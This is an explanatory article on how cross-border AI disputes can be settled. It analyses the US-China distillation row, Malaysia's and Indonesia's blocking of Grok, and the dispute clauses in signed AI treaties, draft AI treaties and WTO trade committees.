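# International Dispute Resolution for AI Governance

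## Cross-border AI disputes and the ways states settle disputes

International dispute resolution covers the procedures that states, and sometimes companies and individuals, use to settle cross-border disagreements. These range from informal talks between two delegations to formal cases before the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations. A forum is any body or procedure to which someone can take a dispute, such as a court, panel, treaty council or mediator.

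Artificial intelligence (AI) easily causes cross-border disputes. A company may train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and offer it to users in a hundred more, each with its own laws on speech, privacy, safety and weapons. No international body has general authority to decide whose rules prevail, or who pays when a system does damage abroad. Most plans for new institutions have other purposes. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, sorts them into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and setting norms, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, doing joint research, and distributing benefits or access. Settling disputes is not one of the seven, but a body that enforced restrictions would face disputes almost immediately, since a state accused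 of cheating would probably deny it.

### Who complains, and about what

| Who complains | Against whom | About what |
|---|---|---|
| A state whose company makes an AI product | Another state | Rules that shut the product out of a market |
| A state whose people suffered harm | The state from which someone runs the system | Failure to prevent the harm |
| A party to an AI agreement | Another party | A breach of the agreement |
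| A company | A government | A ban, fine or condition that damages its business |
| A person | A company, often a foreign one | An injury such as a fake sexual image |
| One society | Another society | What AI ought to be allowed to do, where no common rule applies |

Who brings a complaint largely determines where it can be heard. Only states can sue or be sued at the International Court of Justice. A company that loses a market because of another country's AI rule cannot bring a case at the World Trade Organization; its government would have to bring it. A foreign company can usually bring a claim against a government outside that country's own courts only if an investment treaty allows it. A person who wants a fake image taken down will normally start with the company hosting it, a national regulator or a national court.

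Complaints about broken AI agreements are still rare, partly because there are few agreements to break, and some of those are loose. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an account of the same meeting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi saying more broadly that the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. If one government later accused the other of letting a machine pick targets, they would first have to argue about what their presidents had promised.

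Real episodes rarely stay in one row of the table, as two disputes from 2026 show.

### The distillation dispute

In distillation, developers train a smaller AI model (the "student") on the answers or task demonstrations of a more powerful one (the "teacher"). AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a typical case from 2024, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is common around the world and not illegal in itself, but the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the purpose is to build a competing model.

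In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July US Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of the conduct could be intellectual property theft.

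On 8 September, three US security agencies published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI by name (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies said that Chinese developers had been extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The alleged methods included routing requests through several pathways to gain unauthorised access, and buying premium subscriptions in bulk for whole teams to share (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique (Intelligence Community News, *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*), but they objected to the scale, the means of access and the use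 of the results.

Two Chinese ministries responded the next day. The foreign ministry told Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry made a more legal argument. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote its spokesperson as saying that the accusations were groundless and lacked legal basis, that distillation was a neutral technique American companies also used, and that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese firms on this pretext. Chen and Li also object that the agencies supplied no evidence, whereas ABC News found the advisory more detailed than earlier accusations. Both descriptions may be right, because an advisory can describe a method in detail without proving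 that a particular company used it.

The dispute remains unresolved. A US official told Reuters that in Chengdu the Chinese side had been willing to act against genuine intellectual-property theft but had made no concrete commitments. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 16 November, Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. The presidents met in Shenzhen three days later. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reported that the meeting was warm but did not settle the large disputes over AI chips and export controls.

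### The blocking of Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available through the social network X. In early January 2026, users were using it to make sexualised images of real women, and in some cases children, without consent. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, analysed more than 20,000 images from Grok and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire" and about 2% appeared to show minors (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

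Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, citing a section of the country's communications law. X replied on 7 and 9 January. The regulator said in The Star's *No Grok for now, says MCMC* (2026) that the replies relied mainly on users to report bad images and did not address the risks in Grok's design. On 11 January, the regulator blocked Grok, calling the block "a preventive and proportionate measure".

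Indonesia had blocked Grok a day earlier. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights, dignity and safety (Michigan Public, *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes*, 2026).

The company's position is harder to state because it argued little in public. PBS's *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok* reports that when the Associated Press asked xAI for comment, it received an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies". Musk did say that a government "wants any excuse for censorship", but Radio Royal's *Elon Musk says backlash to AI chatbot deepfake images is excuse* shows that he meant the British government. X did make concessions. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing,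 and that it would block the generation of such images where they are illegal.

Malaysia had meanwhile appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings, without specifying what kind, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). Officials then met X's representatives on 21 January. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reported that the regulator lifted the block two days later, subject to continued monitoring, because X had confirmed that the required safeguards were in place. Indonesia restored access on conditions after X sent a letter setting out technical safeguards, limits on certain features and procedures for handling incidents. An Indonesian official warned that the ministry could reinstate the ban, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

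*The Grok Nudify Controversy* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) treats the affair as another argument for international AI regulation, which the outcome only partly supports. Two governments obtained changes from a foreign company within weeks, on their own authority, and the European Commission opened a separate investigation under EU digital rules on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). But a block on generating images in certain countries affects only users in those countries, so someone elsewhere could still generate an image of a Malaysian woman. The commitments also concerned future images, so a woman whose picture was already circulating would need to bring her own complaint.

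### Disputes about law, facts and values

In 1924 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, defined a dispute as a disagreement on a point of law or fact, or a conflict of legal views or of interests. AI disputes involve all of these, plus disagreements about values, which the definition leaves out. Separating these types of disagreement is useful because a forum that suits one may be useless for another.

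In a legal dispute, the sides disagree about what a rule requires or whether it applies. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention, are a clear example. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that in 2025 most states endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but split over its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross held that the law of armed conflict already implicitly requires such control. The United States held that control and judgment are useful guidance for complying with the law, not existing legal requirements. Whether the law already requires such control is the kind of question judges decide, and answering it does not require examining a weapon.

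A factual dispute is about what happened, such as whether the six companies opened the accounts in question and whether Chinese officials knew. Investigators with access to the American providers' logs and the Chinese companies' training records could probably answer the first question, and perhaps the second. It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. To settle that disagreement, someone would have to work out how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

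States can agree on the law and the facts and still disagree about values. When X promised to block certain images "where it's illegal", it assumed that countries draw the line in different places. One country might ban a chatbot's explicit fiction about imaginary adults while another protects it as free expression. An international court could decide whether a treaty permits the ban, but not which country has the better view of decency. If the court found no rule, it would in effect leave each state free to decide for itself, and the disagreement would continue.

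The categories overlap in practice, and governments choose the label that favours them. American officials speak of theft, while China's commerce ministry replies that there is no legal basis. On this point the American case is weaker than the word "theft" suggests, because terms of use are a contract between a company and its customer. A breach may give OpenAI or Anthropic a claim against the customer, but it does not by itself show that China has broken an obligation to the United States.

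### The means in Article 33

Article 33 of the 1945 UN Charter applies to disputes that could endanger international peace and security. It requires the parties to first seek a solution by peaceful means, and it lists six procedures, along with regional bodies and any other peaceful means the parties prefer. Few AI disputes are grave enough for the article to apply, but its list is the standard one for disputes of any size. The procedures are ordered roughly by how much control the parties give up, from least to most, but the parties need not try them in that order.

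**Negotiation** lets the parties decide whether to meet, what to discuss and whether to agree. The Chengdu talks and the meetings between Malaysian officials and X were both negotiations. The drawback is that the stronger side can wait instead of settling.

In an **enquiry**, a neutral body establishes the facts and the parties decide everything else. In 1904 Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission of admirals found that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation. A similar commission could examine the distillation accusations without ruling on whether the conduct was lawful.

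In **mediation**, a third party helps the sides agree by carrying messages or suggesting terms. **Conciliation** is more formal, with a commission that studies the dispute and proposes terms in a report. Neither binds the parties to a result, although a treaty can oblige a state to take part. Timor-Leste began a conciliation with Australia in 2016 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Australia argued that the commission had no competence, but the commission rejected the argument, and in 2018 the two states signed a treaty on their maritime boundary.

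**Arbitration** ends in a binding decision by adjudicators the parties choose or help to choose. The parties can also define the question, select the law and keep the proceedings confidential, which might matter to a company with trade secrets in its training data. In **judicial settlement**, a standing court with its own judges and rules of procedure decides the dispute. The parties have the least control under this method, but the court already exists when the dispute arises.

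A binding decision creates a legal duty to comply, but no international police force enforces it. The remedy is whatever the forum can order or authorise after a breach, such as an end to the conduct, compensation or sometimes sanctions. In 1977 arbitrators awarded Chile three islands in the Beagle Channel, at the tip of South America. Argentina declared the award void, and by the end of 1978 the two countries were close to war. Non-binding mediation by the Pope led to a 1984 treaty that left the islands with Chile.

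### Consent to jurisdiction

A national court can summon an unwilling defendant, but no court has that power over states in their disputes with each other. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1923 that no state has to submit a dispute to mediation, arbitration or any other form of settlement without its consent. Consent to jurisdiction is a state's agreement, given in advance or for one case, that a forum may decide disputes brought against it.

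Two governments can consent after a dispute has begun, through a special agreement that sends that one case to a court or to arbitrators. They can also consent beforehand, through a treaty clause that usually covers only disputes about that treaty. Or a state can make a general declaration that it accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, often with exceptions, in disputes with other states that have done the same. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, during a case that Nicaragua had brought against it, and China has none in force. So unless a treaty clause covers the distillation dispute, neither country can take it to the court without the other's agreement.

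This explains much of the difference between the two disputes. Malaysia could act without X's consent. X served users there, so Malaysian law applied to the service, and the regulator could withhold something the company wanted. The United States has no such authority over the Chinese government. It can restrict access to chips and accuse companies, and China can retaliate.

Even where states consent, courts and arbitrators need a rule to apply, and there may be none when the disagreement is about values. Negotiators can reach a compromise, but they represent governments, whose views may differ from those of the people who live with the result. Citizens' assemblies are one way to find out what those people would accept after some thought. Organisers choose residents by lot so that the assembly reflects the population. Its members learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations,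 which a government is normally free to reject.

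## Dispute clauses in signed and proposed AI treaties

Governments accept a dispute procedure most easily while drafting a treaty, because none of them yet knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. They have made little use of this opportunity with AI. The only known dispute clause in the two multilateral AI treaties they have signed lets each side refuse a binding decision. More ambitious procedures exist only in researchers' drafts.

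### The two signed treaties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights.

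Article 29 requires parties that disagree about how to interpret or apply the convention to seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They can use the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined, whose tasks under Article 23 include helping with the friendly settlement of disputes.

Suppose Japan and Canada had both ratified the convention, and Japan complained that Canadian police were using a discriminatory face recognition system. The two governments would have to discuss the complaint, and either could bring it to the conference, which could suggest terms or recommend a reading of the disputed article. If Canada rejected the recommendation, Japan could go no further under the convention without Canada's agreement. The two could agree to go to arbitration or to a court, but they could have done that without the clause.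 Still, the clause would put a government that refused to discuss the complaint in breach, and other states would hear about it.

The range of possible disputes is also narrow. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations of this choice. Norway and the EU chose to apply the obligations to companies, the EU through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. A complaint that a government had failed to restrain an AI company would therefore begin with an argument about what that government had promised to do.

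The convention is not in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states, followed by a three-month waiting period. By mid-2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe (2026)). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations by the Berlin think tank GPPi, concludes that the convention's future value depends on ratifications beyond Europe. That is certainly true of the dispute clause, because it binds only parties and most of the companies likely to cause a dispute are American or Chinese.

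China has not signed the Council of Europe convention. It has sponsored its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). One of them, Georgia, has also signed the Council of Europe convention.

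Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching members that need AI products and services with members that can supply them, helping countries build AI capacity, aligning national rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. Any state can join with the approval of the organisation's Council, and a member can leave on a year's notice.

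Neither Magliveras nor the Chinese foreign ministry mentions a procedure for disputes between members. Members may have little to dispute for now, because this kind of cooperation creates few duties that they could accuse each other of breaking, apart from paying the annual contribution. But Magliveras suggests that WAICO could one day adopt legally binding principles on AI. Disagreements about those principles would probably go to WAICO's Council, which must seek consensus but can otherwise decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A member could therefore lose a vote about its own conduct, which cannot happen under the Council of Europe's clause.

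The weight of such a vote would depend on how many states join. If all 29 original signatories ratified, a quorum would be 20 and a decision would need 14 votes (Magliveras puts it at 13, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13). But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras points out that two members would then be a quorum, and that a single vote in favour could be enough. That would require the other member to abstain.

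### A ban with a negotiation clause

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete draft treaty against dangerous AI. Its dispute clause is as mild as the Council of Europe's, but far more would depend on it. The treaty sets limits by how many floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, are used to develop a system. States would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. They would also ban AI at or above human level, regardless of FLOP.

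Article XII of Miotti's draft requires states that disagree about the treaty to consult each other to try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, in line with Article 33 of the UN Charter. The wording is almost identical to the first paragraph of the dispute article in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear treaty also has a second paragraph, with no equivalent in Miotti's draft, that allows the meeting of its parties to offer help, call on the disputants to start a settlement procedure and recommend a time limit.

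A government that suspected cheating could also use a hotline between leaders, raise the matter at a yearly conference in Geneva, or report its suspicion to the UN Security Council. It could not send inspectors, because the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith over a protocol for independent evaluators and an international agency to verify compliance.

A short clause is easier to sign, and a treaty can manage without any dispute clause if a reliable body checks the facts. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty has none and relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect nuclear sites. But the IAEA already existed in 1968, whereas the parties to the compute-cap treaty might well face their first serious accusation before they had agreed on an inspector.

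### Article XI of the Scher draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar ban with a much fuller procedure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group. The institute believes that artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. The researchers acknowledge that no political will for their agreement exists yet.

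The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring and prior approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips must be in a monitored facility. An Executive Council makes the political decisions. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, coordinates inspections and maintains the technical rules.

Article XI sets out what happens when one party suspects another:

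1. Any party can raise a concern, whether about an ambiguous situation, a possible breach or an unjustified use of force under the agreement. It notifies the other party, the Director-General and the Executive Council.
2. The other party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
3. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining party can ask the council to help adjudicate. The council shares any relevant information it holds. It can also have the Technical Body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
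4. The complaining party can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the council approves, the host country has 24 hours to grant access, during which officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.
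5. The council determines whether there was a violation.
6. If there was, the council can require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

The draft makes some of these accusations easier to prove. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits is assumed to be aiming for superintelligence, so the accuser would not have to show intent. Scher and colleagues also argue that numerical limits prevent the disputes that vaguer language would cause, citing the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

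The numerical cap in that treaty spared the United States and the Soviet Union an argument about what the treaty meant, but they still argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded it. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing above the cap, while seismologists disagreed about how to estimate the size of a Soviet explosion from its tremors. The two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988 and agreed on detailed verification rules only in 1990.

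The deadlines in step 2 are based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives states ten days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues halved this because digital developments spread so quickly, and they say that even five days may be too long. A government with a hidden data centre of moderate size could finish a prohibited training run in that time. At the precision the draft uses for counting, an H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second, so about 4,700 of them running at half that speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in five days. Sixteen, the most that anyone could run unmonitored, would need about four years.

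The draft's deadlines are also meant to make the procedure fast enough that a frightened government will wait for a ruling before it attacks. But the deadlines stop when the complaint reaches the council. Article XI sets no time limit for approving an inspection or for deciding whether there was a violation, and those are the decisions such a government would be waiting for.

### The accused member's vote

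The Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China. A challenge inspection needs their consensus, and the articles on the council, inspections and disputes don't require an accused member to recuse itself. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own undeclared data centre, even if the other had credible reports of it. The same consensus rule applies to all of the council's "proactive" decisions, which presumably include finding a violation and calling for sanctions.

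Only the United States and China would initially have a veto over inspections. If Brazil joined, it would have to admit inspectors whenever those two countries agreed to send them, but it could never have either one inspected without that country's consent. The council can add members, and each new member would gain the same veto.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the council small. They consider the United States and China the only two states an agreement could not work without, and believe neither would join on terms that went against its own security. A body that needs few signatures can also change the rules quickly, and the consensus requirement prevents either member from relaxing the training limits alone. These are good reasons for giving both countries a veto over the rules, but they do not show that a country should also have a veto over an inspection of its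 own territory.

A better defence is that the two main rivals would seldom need the council to watch each other. Each would run its own verification programme, using satellites and intelligence services, and the Technical Body would have to give both of them everything it learned. American and Chinese inspectors would both be on site before any training run above 10²² FLOP, and either could withhold approval. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers. Together, these measures would probably catch most cheating at declared facilities. But challenge inspections are mainly for undeclared facilities, where no inspector is present, and the paper notes that governments may be unable to gather intelligence inside a rival's military sites.

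If the accused member blocked an inspection, the accuser would probably treat the refusal as a sign of guilt and could then resort to force. Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence may take Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate. It should normally try sanctions or the Security Council first, but it does not need the Executive Council's permission, and the other parties agree not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. If the attacker is a member of that council, it can presumably block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

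So a single vote can stop the inspection, which is cheap and peaceful, but an air strike requires no vote. This seems backwards. Scher and colleagues might answer that powerful states will use force against a mortal threat whatever a treaty says, and that clear rules at least make the consequences predictable. Even so, a government that could inspect a suspicious building would have less reason to bomb it.

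Taking away the accused member's vote is the obvious fix, but in a council of two it would leave the accuser to decide alone. The rule would need more members to work, preferably some with no stake in the race between the first two. The Covenant of the League of Nations had a similar rule, under which a council report on a dispute could count as unanimous without the votes of the states involved.

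The council that Scher and colleagues propose only slightly resembles the IAEA's governing board, which they say it emulates. That board has 35 members and decides by majority vote. In 2005 it voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations.

Another fix could be modeled on a rule already in the draft. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the training limits immediately, and the change stands for 30 days before it needs the council's approval. A similar rule for inspections would let a team visit a site first and have the council debate the visit afterward.

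### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. They kept the right to request an inspection but reversed the rule for approving one.

| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a request for clarification | 5 days | 10 days |
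| Size of the council | 2 members at first | 41 members |
| Vote on a challenge inspection | It goes ahead only if every member agrees | It goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members vote to stop it within 12 hours |
| The accused state's vote | Counts, if the state is on the council | Does not count |
| Time to let the inspectors in | 24 hours after the council calls for the inspection | Up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country |

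Under the chemical convention, a government can stop an inspection only if 31 other states vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither that government nor the state requesting the inspection can vote. The Scher draft is faster once the council has acted, but this doesn't help if the council never acts.

The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so each has already accepted a rule under which foreign inspectors could come despite its objections. But when Congress put the convention into effect in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Such a refusal would break the treaty, but Washington might likewise refuse a request to enter one of its most secret data centres.

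No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the council never had to decide whether to stop one, and nobody knows how well the rule works under pressure. The threat of inspection may have been enough to deter cheating. Governments may also have feared retaliatory requests or the embarrassment of an inspection that found nothing, and each year without a request may have made the first one seem more hostile. The Scher draft allows up to 20 inspections per country per year, which assumes that states would be much more willing to request them for AI.

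Governments have used the milder clarification procedure. In October 2021, 45 states formally questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia responded within days, well inside the time limit, but largely with questions of its own. A state could meet a five-day deadline in an AI treaty the same way, because checking that a reply has arrived is much easier than agreeing on whether it clarifies anything.

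For disputes in general, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes* is much like the Council of Europe's clause. The parties consult and choose a peaceful means of settlement, which can include the convention's own organs or, if both consent, the International Court of Justice. The treaties differ in what their organs can do if the talks fail. In April 2021 the conference of all Chemical Weapons Convention member states suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention, including its vote, over its use and possession of chemical weapons. The decision passed 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria and Russia both opposed it, and either could have blocked it under a consensus rule.

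A vote cannot force a state to admit inspectors, however. In 1993 the IAEA's board called for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States or China could do the same under any voting rule. To discourage withdrawal, the Scher draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. But a government that meant to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips first. Under a better voting rule, the accused government would at least have to refuse in public, after other states had found the request reasonable.

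### A separate adjudicator

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes several bodies to do the work that Scher and colleagues concentrate in their council. States would first agree on a general convention with shared aims, then add protocols on specific problems. A protocol on safety and security could set up a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint research laboratory, and "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes".

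The protocol could sort AI into four risk tiers, which would give an adjudicator many disputes over classification to settle. Low-risk systems would need no international regulation. Higher-risk ones would need a licence under common safety standards. Only the joint laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop extreme-risk ones until adequate safety measures existed. A company whose most valuable product was near the boundary between the second and third tiers could lose it if it were placed in the third, so the company's government would have a strong reason to contest that classification.

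With a separate adjudicator, the states that negotiate the rules would not have to judge their own compliance. The adjudicator's effectiveness would depend on how states consented to its jurisdiction. If joining the protocol meant accepting its authority, a state could not block a case later, but the United States and China might refuse to join. If each case needed fresh consent, they might join, but the accused state could again prevent a ruling. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest starting with a core group of states and extending the protocol to everyone in time. That might help, since the smaller group could set up the adjudicator and let it build a record on less contentious cases before the largest powers had to decide whether to trust it.

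### Certification and trade restrictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) avoids much of the problem by changing what the international body decides. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, checking whether each had adopted the international safety standards in its own law and could enforce them. The organization would investigate individual companies or training runs only if a government asked it to monitor firms on its behalf.

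Participating states would penalise uncertified countries by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from these countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. In the stronger version of the scheme, a country must write these restrictions into its own law before it can obtain a certificate.

Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally requires other governments to act, and each would rather leave that to the others. Here the restrictions take effect automatically, and governments that want to spare the offender have to organise to change the rules. Enforcement also wouldn't depend on an inspection that the accused state could veto. The state could keep the assessors out, but then it would get no certificate.

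Similar arrangements already exist in finance and aviation. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, places countries with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, although it is unclear from these figures how much of the rise was due to the lists. A failed assessment can also lead to help instead of punishment. After the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to train its staff and resolve a significant safety concern.

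Kyrgyzstan, however, is easier to pressure than a major AI power. Certified states would hesitate to ban every product that had involved American or Chinese AI, and Trager and colleagues concede that the stronger version could collapse if a few key markets left. Secrecy is another problem. A country with advanced AI companies might recommend a safety standard but withhold the technical reasons for it to avoid revealing how its systems work. Another country that failed its assessment under that standard could not check whether the standard was justified.

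A country that lost its certificate would want to appeal to someone other than its competitors. Trager and colleagues consider reserving seats on the organisation's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They admit that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over nuclear power or aviation, and they leave open whether the organisation should belong to the UN.

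ICAO offers one possible model for appeals. Its governing council can decide disputes between member states about the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, and the losing side can appeal to arbitrators or to the International Court of Justice. In May 2025 the council upheld a claim by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had breached the treaty when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. The council ruled even though Russia had left the proceedings the year before.

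An uncertified country could also bypass the organisation and challenge the import bans as breaches of trade law. Trager and colleagues devote an appendix to this risk.

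## Trade disputes over national AI rules

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can challenge each other's AI rules before a WTO panel, and the defending government cannot veto the case. The WTO has more than 160 members, including the United States, China and the EU, and each consented to its jurisdiction by joining. Panels decide only whether a rule restricts trade in a way the treaties forbid, not whether the rule is good. Since 2019, a losing government has often been able to stop a ruling from taking effect.

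### Specific trade concerns about AI

So far, governments have raised complaints about each other's AI rules in committees rather than through litigation. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers mandatory rules for products. A government that drafts such a rule must notify the other members if the rule departs from international standards and could significantly affect their trade. A member that dislikes the draft can then raise a specific trade concern, a complaint that the TBT Committee discusses but does not rule on. The complaining delegation sets out its objections, others can support it, and the responding delegation answers.

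The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, and China raised a concern about it in March 2022. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) describes the main exchanges.

| China's objection | The EU's answer |
|---|---|
| The definition of "AI systems" is too broad | It has to cover future technology, and it builds on the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
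| Regulators should not have access to a system's source code | They need it to check high-risk systems, and must give reasons when they ask for it |
| The procedures for checking that products comply raise problems | Providers follow the procedures that the relevant product laws already require |
| The penalties are disproportionate | They follow the model of earlier EU laws, such as the one on data protection |

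China got very little from raising the issue in the committee. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025) reports that China eventually stopped asking for a narrower definition, and that the definition in the final law was still broad. The EU explained its draft but showed little interest in changing it. Azevedo also finds the committee's discussions superficial, although governments may have said more to each other in private.

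The committee also works best while a law is still a draft, but legislators can change the draft after other governments have commented on it. The Commission's first proposal did not ban emotion recognition, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). That ban came later, so other governments could hardly have commented on it in 2021.

By mid-2025, Lachmann had found 47 TBT concerns about the digital side of products, such as software and cybersecurity. The EU was the respondent in 16, and China raised 14 of those. One was about emergency lane-keeping systems, which steer a drifting car back into its lane. The United States raised or supported 25 of the 47, many of them about Chinese cybersecurity rules. Some of these complaints have become routine. Between 2017 and November 2025, members raised China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times, often by referring to what they had said at the previous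 meeting.

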